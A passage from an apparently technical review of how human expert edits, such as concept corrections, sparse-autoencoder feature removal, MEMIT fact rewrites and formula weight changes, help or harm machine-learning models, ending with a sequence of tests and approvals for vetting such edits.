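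For kidney injury, the clinical team pointed out that the instructions covered only the patient's condition, not the type of surgery. The second round added the type of surgery, more specific questions and examples from the clinician, and the AUC rose by 0.10. The third round added precise definitions and medications, which raised the AUC for the main period but not for the later patients.

The final models also beat existing clinical scores, which reached 0.75 for brain injury and at most 0.66 for kidney injury in the main period. The researchers imitated a clinician who lists risk factors once and never revises them, using lists that relied largely on an AI tool. Models based on these lists reached 0.88 for brain injury and 0.70 for kidney injury.

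None of these comparisons isolates what the clinicians contributed. Each round changed several things at once, and the brain injury data changed after round 1. The agent's results also vary by chance from run to run, so some gains might have come from just running it again. Data scientists took part in every review, and someone without medical training could have noticed the gap between campuses. *More Than "Means to an End"* (Sivaraman, Vossler and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with HACHI's, acknowledges that the benefit of expert involvement remains difficult to measure.

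A fairer test would run the agent for the same number of rounds with no feedback, with feedback from data scientists alone, and with feedback from both data scientists and clinicians, then score all three models on the same new patients. Those patients' records would need checking first, as the brain bleed question shows. If the patients included children who already had a diagnosis, the model built without feedback might score highest.

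## Correcting the concepts a model has detected

When HACHI's clinical team rewrote a question, the change applied to every patient. In a concept bottleneck model, an expert can instead change the answer to one question for one patient. Researchers have tested these concept corrections mostly in simulations, where they can set how often the expert is wrong.

### The two stages

The first stage of a concept bottleneck model gives each named concept a score between 0 and 1, and the second, often a simple weighted sum, turns those scores into an answer. Suppose the second stage of an invented skin cancer model is

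log-odds of melanoma = −2 + 3 × streaks + 1 × dots

The first stage gives a mole 0.1 for streaks and 0.9 for dots, so the log-odds are −0.8 and the predicted risk is 31%. If a dermatologist judges that streaks are present and replaces the 0.1 with 1, the predicted risk rises to 87%, even if the dermatologist is mistaken.

Koh and colleagues tested such models on knee X-rays and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with the birds described by 112 yes-or-no attributes such as black wings. They simulated the expert by replacing some of the model's wrong concept values with the values recorded in the dataset, which raised accuracy well above that of an ordinary neural network. Collins and colleagues call this simulated expert, who never makes mistakes, an oracle. The result shows how much true values could improve a model, but no person made the corrections.

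The bird corrections also gave the model information that a person looking at the photograph might not have, because they were based on what the species usually looks like. The original annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows had black wings, they recorded black wings for every crow.

The choice of annotations makes a large difference to the results. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, followed the same setup and reached 99.8% accuracy by correcting all 112 concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues instead used the annotations of individual photographs and included only 25 species. Correcting every concept raised their model's accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6%.

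### Dermatologists and blackjack players

Furby and colleagues replaced the oracle with real people. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed 10 photographs, each showing either a melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The participants saw the model's diagnosis and its scores for 22 concepts, and could change any score with a slider. Seven of the twelve did so, making the 93 changes mentioned in the first section across about 32 of the 120 diagnoses.

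The changes mostly brought the concept values closer to the dataset's labels, but the model's diagnoses were mostly no more accurate afterward, and became less accurate as participants changed more concepts. Participants' own diagnoses were about equally accurate whether they had used the sliders (78.6%) or not (78.0%).

Expert error alone can't explain this, because the concept values had improved. One reason is that many of the changes were not meant as corrections. In 45 of the 93, the participant chose a middling value or moved the same slider more than once, which Furby and colleagues interpret as uncertainty or as exploring how the model would respond. Only 44 changes switched a concept between present and absent. Furby and colleagues also suspect that the model weighed the concepts differently from the dermatologists.

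Another study using the same skin images supports the idea that the problem lay partly in the model. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, corrected concepts with the dataset's own labels, so no human editor could make a mistake. The model's average error still rose under three of the four training methods they tried.

The dermatology study is too small to support firm conclusions. It has only 32 corrected cases, so one diagnosis changes the accuracy by three percentage points, and the same ten photographs recur among the cases. The model was also right on only 70% of these photographs, compared with 88% of its test set, and the participants had no patient histories.

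Furby and colleagues ran a larger study with 104 people, mostly university staff and students, who played blackjack with advice from a model. The concepts included the sum of the player's cards, which anyone can check. One version of the model recommended the best move 98.9% of the time. The other, trained on a different design of aces and sevens, did so 81.3% of the time. Players' changes maintained or raised the weaker model's accuracy and lowered the stronger model's.

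The break-even formula predicts this pattern, but exploration may account for some of it. Of the 84 changes to the stronger model, 73 were exploratory, so many of the players who made it less accurate may just have been trying out the sliders.

### Attributes that nobody can see

Part of a bird is often hidden in a photograph, and researchers commonly record an attribute as absent when they can't see it. Shin and colleagues tested this practice on photographs for which the model had already detected every concept correctly. Corrections should have changed nothing, but the error kept rising as they entered more values, to more than seven times its original level.

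The black tern shows why. Its wings are black even when they are out of view, so an editor who marks "black wings" as absent replaces a correct value with a wrong one. An editor with no false beliefs about terns can still make this mistake, because the form offers only "present" and "absent", with no option for "can't see". Since the model had every concept right, its original error was presumably low, and seven times that error may still affect only a modest number of birds.

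Majority voting can also make true corrections harmful. Most black terns in the dataset have black underparts, but a few have white ones. After majority voting, the model learns that black terns always have black underparts. If someone correctly enters white for one of the unusual terns, the model may name the wrong species. Shin and colleagues found that corrections reduced the error for these birds only when they falsely changed the value to black.

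They warn that the same thing could happen with people. Their example is a model that predicts occupations from photographs, uses race as a concept, and has learned from majority-voted data in which most physicians were white. It might recognize an Asian physician as a physician only after someone changed the recorded race to white. They concede that the example is somewhat exaggerated.

### Deliberately wrong corrections

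Park and colleagues studied the effect of mistakes in the training labels by flipping a share of the concept labels at random before training, so that some birds with black wings were labeled as not having them. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered the bird model's accuracy from 74.3% to 50.3%, and flipping 40% lowered it to 4.0%.

They then deliberately entered wrong values for randomly chosen concepts. A few wrong values only slightly reduced the performance of the model trained on clean labels, but they caused a pronounced further drop in the models trained on noisy labels.

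True corrections helped the noisy models less too:

| Training labels flipped | Accuracy after correcting every concept |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 53.1% |

A model trained with 40% of labels flipped was less accurate, even with perfect concept values, than the clean model without any corrections. Its second stage had learned its weights from faulty labels. For example, it gave very little weight to a grey back when identifying Le Conte's sparrow, though this was one of the most informative attributes in the clean model, so correcting that value has little effect.

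Experts who label carelessly can therefore weaken the model and also make it more sensitive to their later mistakes. However, random flips don't imitate a shared misunderstanding well. If a group of specialists always uses the word "streaks" for something else, the second stage learns their meaning of the word, and their later corrections may work well despite the wrong name.

### An expert who is right 80% of the time

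The robot experiment by Skirzyński and colleagues, introduced in the section on theory, shows how much the effect of corrections depends on the model's design. Their program looked for robots whose predicted type had more than a 20% chance of changing if someone corrected their concepts. The simulated expert then replaced at most one, at most three or all of those robots' concept values. The table compares the standard model from that section with three variants.

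| Model | No corrections | At most one | At most three | No limit | No limit, expert never errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Concept embedding model | 84.2% | 85.4% | 84.5% | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Probabilistic model | 86.8% | 85.4% | 82.9% | 84.3% | 90.2% |
| Energy-based model | 87.3% | 84.4% | 81.4% | 85.4% | 91.0% |

An ordinary neural network without concepts reached 88% accuracy on the same robots. With one correction per robot, the expert made the standard model about as accurate as that network. With no limit on corrections, the same expert left the model two percentage points less accurate than the network, so most of the effort of checking concepts was wasted.

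The probabilistic and energy-based models were less accurate with this expert's help than without it, at every limit. At one correction, the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, but at three they are four to six points.

The probabilistic model represents each concept as a set of numbers calculated from the image. A correction replaces those numbers with a stored set for "present" or "absent". The model's detector could not recognize knees, so training made the two stored sets for knees nearly identical. Correcting that concept therefore removed the information from the image, and the expert's answer made almost no difference.

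The energy-based model predicts the robot's type directly from the image until someone corrects a concept. After that, it predicts from the concept values, so one correction makes it depend on all the other detected concepts, including the wrong ones. Even when the expert made no mistakes, a single correction lowered the model's accuracy from 87.3% to 85.0%.

Experts can also know something that the list of concepts leaves out. A robot's type depended most on whether its feet were pointy or flat. In a second version of the experiment, the concepts named only the six foot shapes in the training images, and 40% of the test robots had other shapes. For those robots, the correct answer for every foot concept was "absent", and an expert had nowhere to enter "pointy". After every concept was perfectly corrected, the standard model classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the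 others.

### Leakage

Concept scores can carry information about the answer beyond what the concepts' names describe, which is called leakage. Suppose the first stage of the invented skin cancer model gives most moles with streaks a streak score of 0.7, but gives 0.9 when the mole also has an irregular border, which is not on the list of concepts. Both scores mean "streaks present", but a second stage trained on them can learn that 0.9 indicates a more dangerous mole. A dermatologist who confirms the streaks replaces either score with 1, which removes the information about the border.

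To test this, Skirzyński and colleagues had the program make corrections using the model's own answers. For example, if the model gave a concept a score of 0.7, the program entered "present". This changes no answer about any concept, so any loss of accuracy must come from replacing the score with a definite answer. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, for the robots that the program selected for correction.

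| Model and concepts | Model's own answers | True answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, concepts from the true rule | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Concept embedding, concepts from the true rule | −16.4 | +18.0 |
| Probabilistic, concepts from the true rule | −15.3 | +3.2 |
| Energy-based, concepts from the true rule | −11.2 | −1.6 |
| Standard, concepts labeled by an image model | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Standard, concepts written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |

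The three variants lost 11 to 16 points before the expert contributed anything, so the corrections had to make up for that loss. This helps explain why an 80% accurate expert improved the standard model but made two of the others worse.

The last two rows come from models whose concepts were chosen or labeled by an automated system, a common way to avoid paying annotators. Replacing these models' own answers about the concepts with true ones did not improve their accuracy. When an image model had labeled the concepts, correcting every concept to its true value lowered accuracy across all the test robots from 71.9% to 53.6%, close to guessing.

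The same happened with real images. Skirzyński and colleagues trained models on skin photographs labeled with seven concepts. When clinicians had labeled the concepts, correcting all seven raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%. When an image model had labeled them, accuracy fell from 69.7% to 60.0% after up to two corrections and returned to 68.8% after all seven. In the bird photographs, the model with automatic labels started at 84.8%, compared with 39.6% for the model with human labels, but fell to 44.5% once every concept was correct. A buyer who compared the two bird models without corrections would therefore choose the one that corrections make much less accurate, though the bird figures come from a single training run.

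Leakage may also be why true corrections failed on the skin images that Shin and colleagues used, though they suspected as well that the list of concepts was too short to determine the diagnosis. One way to prevent leakage is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the second stage receives it. This usually makes the uncorrected model less accurate, but Shin and colleagues found that well-chosen corrections quickly narrowed the gap. Training the second stage on true concept values rather than predicted ones also generally made corrections more effective, since a correct editor will enter true values.

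### A wrong sign constraint that passes an accuracy check

People can also edit the second stage permanently. In the robot experiment, robots with knees were less likely to be "Glorps", one of the two types, so the true weight for knees was negative. Skirzyński and colleagues required the weight to be zero or higher, which set it to zero. They argue that a sensible person might make this mistake, because both types of robot can have knees and the detector can't recognize knees anyway.

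The constrained model was 91.5% accurate in training, compared with 93.0% for the unconstrained one. Someone who wanted the model to agree with expert knowledge would probably accept a loss of 1.5 points. A test on new robots would have been even more misleading, because the constrained model was more accurate there. The unconstrained model relied on a knee detector that was no better than chance, and the constrained model avoided the resulting errors by ignoring the detector.

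The harm appeared only when someone corrected the concepts. Correcting all of them truthfully improved the unconstrained model by about 8 points but the constrained model by only 1 or 2, which left the unconstrained model more accurate. Knees were the concept that most often needed correcting, and the constraint had made the correct answer about them useless.

The constraint was a false belief, but whether it did harm depended on whether people would correct the model's concepts. If nobody did, it made the model better. To find the problem, a tester would have to compare the two models both before and after corrections.

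### Reusing a correction on similar cases

*Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that reuses concept corrections. It stores each correction with the model's internal description of the case, then applies that correction automatically when a new case is similar enough to the stored one.

They tried this on a model that recognized handwritten digits and then classified each as odd or even. They had removed 95% of the nines from its training data. Accuracy rose from 22.5% to 93.7% on the new images to which the system applied a stored correction, and from 91.2% to 94.0% overall.

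The stored corrections were simulated and always true. Steinmann and colleagues acknowledge that they assume correct feedback, and that a malicious user could harm later outputs by storing wrong corrections. An honest mistake would spread in the same way. If someone had labeled an unusual nine as a four, the system would relabel similar nines as fours and classify them as even instead of odd. But someone who discovers a bad correction can delete it from the memory, whereas its effect on a model retrained on people's corrections is hard to isolate.

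### Choosing which concepts to check

Several of these problems become smaller when people correct fewer concepts and choose them well. A simple method is to ask about the concepts whose scores are closest to 0.5. In the bird model, Shin and colleagues had to correct 43 randomly chosen concepts to halve the error, but only 12 when they started with the most uncertain. Park and colleagues found that the same method helped models trained on faulty labels:

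| Training labels flipped | No corrections | 10 random concepts | 10 most uncertain concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 76.8% | 87.0% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 62.1% | 82.0% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 6.3% | 10.7% |

For the model with 20% of its labels flipped, combining this method with a training procedure less sensitive to small disturbances raised the figure to 85.1%. Neither remedy helped much when 40% of the labels were flipped.

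These experiments used true values, but a real person may be least reliable on the same concepts whose scores are uncertain, as the language model was on the robots' knees. The method also misses mistakes made with high confidence. If a detector gives a false finding a score of 0.98, nobody will be asked about it. Shin and colleagues estimated the effect of this with a method that always picks the concept with the largest actual error. That method worked exceptionally well, but it requires knowing the true values in advance.

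### Letting experts say they are unsure

An expert who can't see a bird's wings could enter 0.5 instead of 0, but this helps only if the model can use such an answer. In the digit-adding experiment by Collins and colleagues, a little uncertainty in the training labels helped models handle moderately unsure users, even when the labels and the users were not equally uncertain.

Real people's uncertainty is harder to use. Annotators of the bird photographs could mark each answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Someone has to decide what probability "probably" stands for, and Collins and colleagues found that this choice affects the model's accuracy. A single mark for wing color also doesn't show whether the annotator was deciding between black and brown or had no idea.

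### Shuffling the concept labels

Even if corrections raise accuracy, researchers need to check that the gain came from the meaning of the concepts. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, ran such a check on a model that compares images and text through a shared list of concepts. Their correction raised the score of every concept that a label marked as present in the image. As a control, they shuffled the labels among the concepts, so that each image received the same number of increases but for the wrong concepts.

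| Images | No corrections | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (everyday objects and animals) | 81.74% | 87.06% | 81.08% |
| Birds | 76.46% | 83.16% | 53.54% |

Raising arbitrary scores did not help, so the gain depended on which concepts the labels named. Wrong corrections can also harm the model, whose performance fell by 23 points when the bird labels were shuffled.

Correcting with the real labels also made some right answers wrong, and stronger corrections did so more often. On ImageNet, the real labels fixed 41% of the wrong answers (about 3,750 images) and made 2.7% of the right ones wrong (about 1,090). On the bird images, they fixed about 830 answers and made about 440 wrong.

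The shuffle can't rule out that the labels revealed the correct class. Shi and colleagues labeled their training images with an object detector, which searched each image only for concepts linked to its correct class. If they labeled the test images in the same way, a photograph of a crow could receive only labels that belong to crows, and part of the gain would come from revealing the species. Shuffling the labels among the concepts removes this advantage too, so the control would give the same result whether or not the labels had provided it. Swapping labels between photographs of the same species would be a better check. If the gain survived the swap, the corrections would have helped mainly by identifying the species.

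## Edits to the internals of language models

The parts of an ordinary language model have no names, unlike the attributes in the bird model, which people named before training it. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers and recalculates the list in every layer, and a single number usually responds to many unrelated things. Anyone who wants to edit a part of the model must first work out what it does.

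Suppose a hospital uses a language model to sort patients' messages by urgency. An engineer finds a part of the model that is active on words such as "she" and "Mrs." and removes it so that a patient's sex cannot affect the result. The engineer may have misunderstood what the part does, since it might also respond to mentions of pregnancy. Or the engineer may understand the part but be wrong that sex is irrelevant, since sudden abdominal pain can be more urgent in a woman who might be pregnant. In either case, the edit carries the engineer's mistake into the model. Even if the engineer is right about both the part and the relevance of sex, the method of removal may change more of the model than it should.

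### Removing parts that a person judges irrelevant

Researchers make the parts easier to interpret with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a sum of fixed directions, only a few of which are active at a time:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here x is the list of numbers at one place in the model, each v is a direction, each f is how strongly that direction is active, b is a constant, and ε is the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Researchers call each direction a feature, though "internal feature" is clearer because a direction is not an input like age or temperature. To remove a feature, they set its f to zero.

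In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used the internal features of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to repair a classifier that told professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. The researchers identified the 67 features that most affected its answers. For each one, they read passages that activated it and looked at which words became more or less likely without it. They removed the 55 features they judged irrelevant to profession, then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

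| Classifier | Profession right | Output matches gender | Profession right in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by human judgment | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then trained further on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed by measured effect on gender | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

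The human choices worked as well overall as choices based on the gender labels, and better for the worst-served group. An accuracy test on biographies like the training data could not have favored this edit, because gender predicts profession perfectly in those biographies. Further training on the same biased data didn't bring the gender signal back, unlike in the pneumonia example, where the wheezing curve absorbed the effect of asthma.

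The conditions were close to ideal. The researchers knew what to look for because they had put the gender problem into the data themselves, and they also judged the features. Hardly anyone would dispute that gender should not decide whether a biography describes a nurse. The experiment shows that removing features can work when the person judging them is right about both the features and the task, but it did not test what happens when that person is wrong. The method also depended on the autoencoder. When Marks and colleagues tried to judge individual neurons instead, they could interpret almost none of them and gave up.

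*SAEBench* (2025) turned the experiment into an automatic benchmark, in which a statistical probe chooses the features to remove. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the removal achieves:

score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (best achievable accuracy − original accuracy)

By this formula, the human judgments in the table score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. Human evaluation and a language model both confirmed that the probe's choices matched the intended concepts. But a benchmark that compares autoencoders without a human editor can't measure how often people choose badly.

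### How reliably people interpret internal features

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, studied the interpretation step without editing a model. Three researchers with experience in the field examined internal features of Gemma-2-9b, an open language model. For each feature, they saw passages that activated it and explanations written by three other language models. They decided whether the explanations were good and, if not, what had gone wrong. Each expert labeled 85 to 106 features by hand, and a classifier extended those labels to all 16,384 features.

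One expert read the machine-written explanations before the passages. For a feature that the explanations summarized as "missing", this expert searched the passages for that idea, found few matches and rejected the explanation. The expert then looked more closely, found paraphrases such as "citation omitted", and reversed the decision. The same thing happened with two more features. Kim and colleagues attribute the reversals to anchoring, the tendency to stick close to whatever one sees first. The two experts who formed their own idea before reading the explanations did not show this pattern. Three features and one person are weak evidence, and the reversals may well have been correct. But the result is consistent with the experiment by Daee and colleagues, in which people's answers moved toward the model's estimate when they saw it first.

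Much like the people who deleted words from the film review model, the experts made little use of the numerical scores for each explanation. Two mostly ignored the scores, and the third consulted them but never changed a judgment because of them.

Agreement between pairs of experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts differed mainly in how strict they were. One would accept an explanation for a feature in which another saw no coherent pattern, so one might edit a feature that the other would leave alone. These figures probably rest on few cases, since only 33 features received hand labels from more than one expert.

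One of the researchers built a reference set for scoring the labels, with help from a language model. The score was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories.

| Labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic baseline | 0.36 |
| One expert, hand labels and automatic extension together | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| One expert, hand labels only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| One expert, automatic extension only | 0.23 to 0.29 |
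| All three experts combined | 0.62 |

The panel's advantage in the last row comes mostly from replacing automatic labels with human ones, which produced a net gain of 158 correct labels over the three sessions. Majority voting added 9. The reference set contained only features that at least one expert had labeled by hand, so the panel's labels there were all human. They scored about the same as each expert's own hand labels. Nobody knows the true meaning of these features, so the reference labels are also one person's interpretation.

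Even an accurate explanation can mislead an editor. One feature in the study was active on words that start with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. An editor who removed the "sta" feature to make the model ignore all such words would miss "state", one of the most common.

Short labels can also fail to distinguish one feature from another. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalyzed 722 human-labeled features that Marks and colleagues had released. The features had only 235 distinct labels, and 82% shared a label with at least one other feature. "Plural nouns" described 101 features, though the annotators noted that some were active mainly in algebra or in scientific writing. On average, a label narrows the choice to about seven features. The overlap is high partly because many of the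 labeled features concern the same area of grammar. It also matters less to someone who inspects every feature, as Marks and colleagues did, than to someone who searches a catalog for "plural nouns" and edits the first result.

A label may also correctly describe what activates a feature but be wrong about what the feature does to the output. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators judged interpretations that covered both the activation and the effect. They agreed closely on how plausible the interpretations of 40 features were (a kappa of 0.84), but less on a relation label for each feature (0.58). Two annotators can agree that an interpretation is plausible even when it is wrong.

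A sparse autoencoder finds different features when it starts from different random numbers. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, paired the most similar features from two such autoencoders and removed each in turn. The two removals had nearly the same effect for only 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the setting. These were image models, so the figures may differ for language models. If the pattern holds, an editor's careful judgment of a feature may not still apply after someone retrains the autoencoder.

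### Rewriting a stored fact

Several methods let an editor correct a single fact without interpreting features one by one. The editor supplies only a subject, a relation and an answer, and the method writes the new fact directly into the model's weights. MEMIT, a widely used method from 2023, relies on earlier findings that some middle layers work like a lookup table. When the model processes a name, these layers convert a key that represents the name into a value that adds information about the person or thing named.

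Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, analyzed what else such an edit changes. One of their edits moves the origin of Spike Hughes, a musician, from London to Philadelphia. MEMIT does this in two steps:

1. It searches for an internal state at the last word of the name that makes the model continue "Spike Hughes originates from" with "Philadelphia".
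2. It adjusts the weights W of several middle layers so that the key for the name retrieves that state. It does so by minimizing the sum of ‖Wk − m‖² over old and new pairs of keys k and values m, so that other names keep their old values.

The key represents Hughes but not the question about him, because a language model processes text from left to right and its state at "Hughes" cannot depend on the words that follow. The search favors any state that produces "Philadelphia" after "originates from", and a state that produces it after almost any phrase can score just as well. The model may therefore learn that Hughes comes from Philadelphia, or it may learn to answer "Philadelphia" whenever Hughes comes up.

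Ye and colleagues measured how often the edited models gave the new answer a higher probability than the correct one on questions the edit should not affect, such as Hughes's profession or another person's origin.

| Model | Other facts about the subject, before | After | Same relation, other subjects, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 72.9% | 10.4% | 18.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.4% | 70.3% | 16.2% | 21.2% |
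| Qwen3.5 9B | 6.3% | 75.3% | 13.8% | 18.6% |

The edit added only five to eight percentage points for other subjects, but for other facts about the same subject, it made the new answer more likely than the right one in most cases. The model might still not write "Philadelphia" as Hughes's profession, since a third answer could be more likely than either. The figures also come from tests where the model completed unfinished sentences, not from chat.

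Part of the problem is that the search in the first step normally runs with a high learning rate, which pushes the internal state far outside its usual range. On Llama, lowering the rate reduced the side effects more than a version of MEMIT designed specifically to prevent them.

In chat, the edited models often reasoned fluently from the new fact. After an edit that moved Wanne-Eickel Central Station from Germany to Switzerland, a model asked about the local languages named Switzerland's four official languages and the canton where the station supposedly lies. Another language model graded such answers from 0 to 100 by whether they followed from the new fact. On the three models in the table, answers averaged 52 to 61 after MEMIT edits, compared with 3 to 6 without an edit. With ROME, a related method, 57% of Qwen's answers received the top grade, but 24% received the lowest, for falling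 back on the old fact, so an editor can't assume that a correction will reach every question that depends on it.

All of these edits were deliberately false, so the results measure the method's effects, not how often people enter wrong facts. They suggest that even a true edit about Hughes's origin may damage what the model produces about his career, and that a false one entered by mistake may lead to answers that sound well informed but contain invented supporting details.

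### Editing named factors outside the network

*IDEA*, whose experiment the first section described, avoids most of the interpretation problem by attaching a small readable model to the language model. The language model proposes yes-or-no factors for a decision, such as whether a loan applicant has stable employment. A program then asks it how likely approval is for many combinations of factors, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and fits a formula to the answers:

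log-odds of approval = α + Σ βⱼfⱼ + Σ γᵢⱼfᵢfⱼ

Each f is 1 if the factor is present and 0 if not, each β is the weight of one factor, and each γ adjusts for a pair of factors. For a new applicant, the language model only sets the f values, and the decision is calculated from the formula.

An expert can exclude a factor by setting its β and all its γs to zero, which guarantees that it has no influence. In one example, excluding credit history raises an applicant's chance of approval from 21.6% to 52.3%. *IDEA* reports that telling language models to ignore a factor reduced its influence by only 6% to 43%.

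In the test on 100 wrong answers, edits to the formula corrected 38 and instructions in words corrected 12. Each decision had only two possible answers, so any edit that flipped a wrong answer corrected it. Random changes to the weights that flipped 38 of these answers would have scored just as well. The test therefore shows that editing the formula changes decisions more readily than instructions do, but not how much the experts' knowledge contributed.

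The test also left out any harm the edits did to correct answers, and a small amount would cancel the gain. The most accurate version of the system was right 78.6% of the time, or about 367 correct answers for every 100 errors. If the edits had applied to all of those cases and made more than about 10% of the correct answers wrong, they would have introduced more errors than they fixed.

In another test in *IDEA*, three credit analysts listed the factors they considered important without seeing the system's list. They named three that it lacked, including the applicant's existing relationship with the bank. Adding these raised accuracy on a set of German loan decisions by 2.3 points. This is better evidence of useful expert knowledge than the 38 corrections, because the loan data were not limited to errors. Removing a single factor and refitting the formula lowered accuracy on the same loans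 by 3.2 points on average, and by 8.4 points when the factor was employment stability. An expert who wrongly set that factor's weight to zero without refitting could lower accuracy further.

An editor also cannot fix an error by changing the weights if the language model has filled in a factor incorrectly. Such errors accounted for 32% of a sample of wrong answers from the largest version. A smaller version, for example, marked a decision-maker as thorough although the text said that he had dismissed a proposal without reviewing the data.

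### Side effects of the method and mistakes of the editor

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of steering language models that had missed emergencies in patients' messages. It counted both repairs and damage, and it shows why random edits make a useful comparison. The study used statistics to choose which components to change, so none of the results reflect a human editor's mistakes.

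| Change to the model | Missed emergencies repaired | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 medical concepts linked to the emergency, switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts, switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features, raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Internal state shifted toward that of detected emergencies | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The first two rows come from a language model with built-in named concepts. Its 17 repairs would look like a modest success in a test like the one in *IDEA*, but random changes did no worse, and both lost more emergencies than they gained. The autoencoder test is weak because the researchers trained the autoencoder on only 400 cases. Shifting the internal state gave a net gain of 15, but these counts cover only real emergencies, so they leave out any new false alarms.

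The same model's internal numbers separated emergencies from harmless messages almost perfectly (AUC 0.98), but changing the components associated with this distinction mostly failed to change the model's answers. An editor could therefore be right about what a component represents and about what the model should do, and still fix little or cause damage.

There is much less evidence about the editors themselves. *DECODE* measured human interpretations but edited nothing. Ye and colleagues made false edits, but chose them deliberately. People made the edits in *Sparse Feature Circuits* and *IDEA*, but neither compared good human judgments with bad ones under the same method, as the simulations with named concepts did. The professor and nurse classifier would suit such a comparison. Several people who did not know about the gender problem could each judge the 67 features, and researchers could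 remove the features each person rejected from a fresh copy of the classifier. Removing the same number of features at random would show how much damage the method itself does, and differences between people's results would show how much depends on who makes the edit.

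## Tests and approvals an edit should pass

A gate is a test or approval that an edit must pass before it takes effect. An edit can do harm because the editor holds a false belief, takes a narrow view or makes a slip, or because the rest of the model cannot use a correct change. No single gate detects all four problems. A test on past cases can expose a narrow view, but an edit based on a false belief will pass if the records contain the same error. A second expert may question the belief but overlook a slip, such as one wrong code in a list of 200.

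A reasonable sequence begins with the cheapest checks:

| Step | Harm it can detect | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the reason and the predicted effect | Slips, some false beliefs | Argued for |
| 2. Inspect every decision the edit changes | Slips, narrow views | Decades of use in laboratories, but no controlled comparison |
| 3. Compare both versions on the same unseen cases | False beliefs and narrow views, if the records are sound | Simulations and tests on past data |
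| 4. Repeat the comparison for subgroups | Narrow views | Simulations |
| 5. Compare both versions again after people correct them | Harm that appears only with corrections | Simulated corrections |
| 6. Release in stages | Faults that depend on live data | Mostly argued for |
| 7. Keep a way back | None, but it limits the harm from anything missed | Argued for |

Most of the evidence for steps 3 and 4 comes from automated updates, such as retraining. The same statistics apply to an expert's edit, but the typical size and frequency of errors may differ.

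### Before the test

The written reason should make a prediction that someone can check, such as "will silence the alert for patients on anticoagulants, about 10 a month", rather than just say "improves the alert". In Oregon, an edit that should have made an aspirin alert fire less often at least doubled its firings. Comparing the firings with a written prediction would have shown immediately that something was wrong.

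The editor has to write the prediction before seeing any results. In *BRIDGE*, a study of automatic model updates, Sunaryono (2026) recorded each analysis plan with a cryptographic hash, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. An editor could protect a prediction the same way.

Next, someone runs the old and new versions on recent cases and lists every case where their outputs differ. The correct answers don't need to be known. Ripple-down rules use stored cases in a similar way. If the model produces a risk score, nearly every score may change slightly, so the list should contain the patients who cross a treatment threshold and those whose scores change most.

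The comparison has to cover the output of the whole system. Partners HealthCare managed its alert rules with ten separate editing tools, according to *A study of diverse clinical decision support rule authoring environments*. Dose rules for patients with weak kidneys were in one tool and dose rules for elderly patients were in another, so an edit that looked correct in one tool could conflict with a rule in the other when an elderly patient had weak kidneys.

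### The paired test

Suppose an edit to a triage model changes 30 decisions from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right in a test on 1,000 unseen cases. Accuracy falls by one percentage point.

McNemar's test, the standard method for this comparison, uses only the 50 changed decisions. If the edit had no overall effect, each would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 would occur about 20% of the time. The loss is therefore not significant at the usual 5% level. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 0.4.

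If d is the share of decisions that change and δ is the true loss, the number of cases needed is

n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))² / δ²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the loss. With d = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, n is about 3,900.

An unpaired test, which runs the two versions on different patients, would need far more cases, about 14,700 for each version if the original model is right 90% of the time.

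The paired test also needs the true answer for only some of the cases. When both versions give the same output, they are both right or both wrong, so the true answer cannot affect the comparison. Only the cases where the decision changed, about 200 of the 3,900, need an expert's review or a follow-up test.

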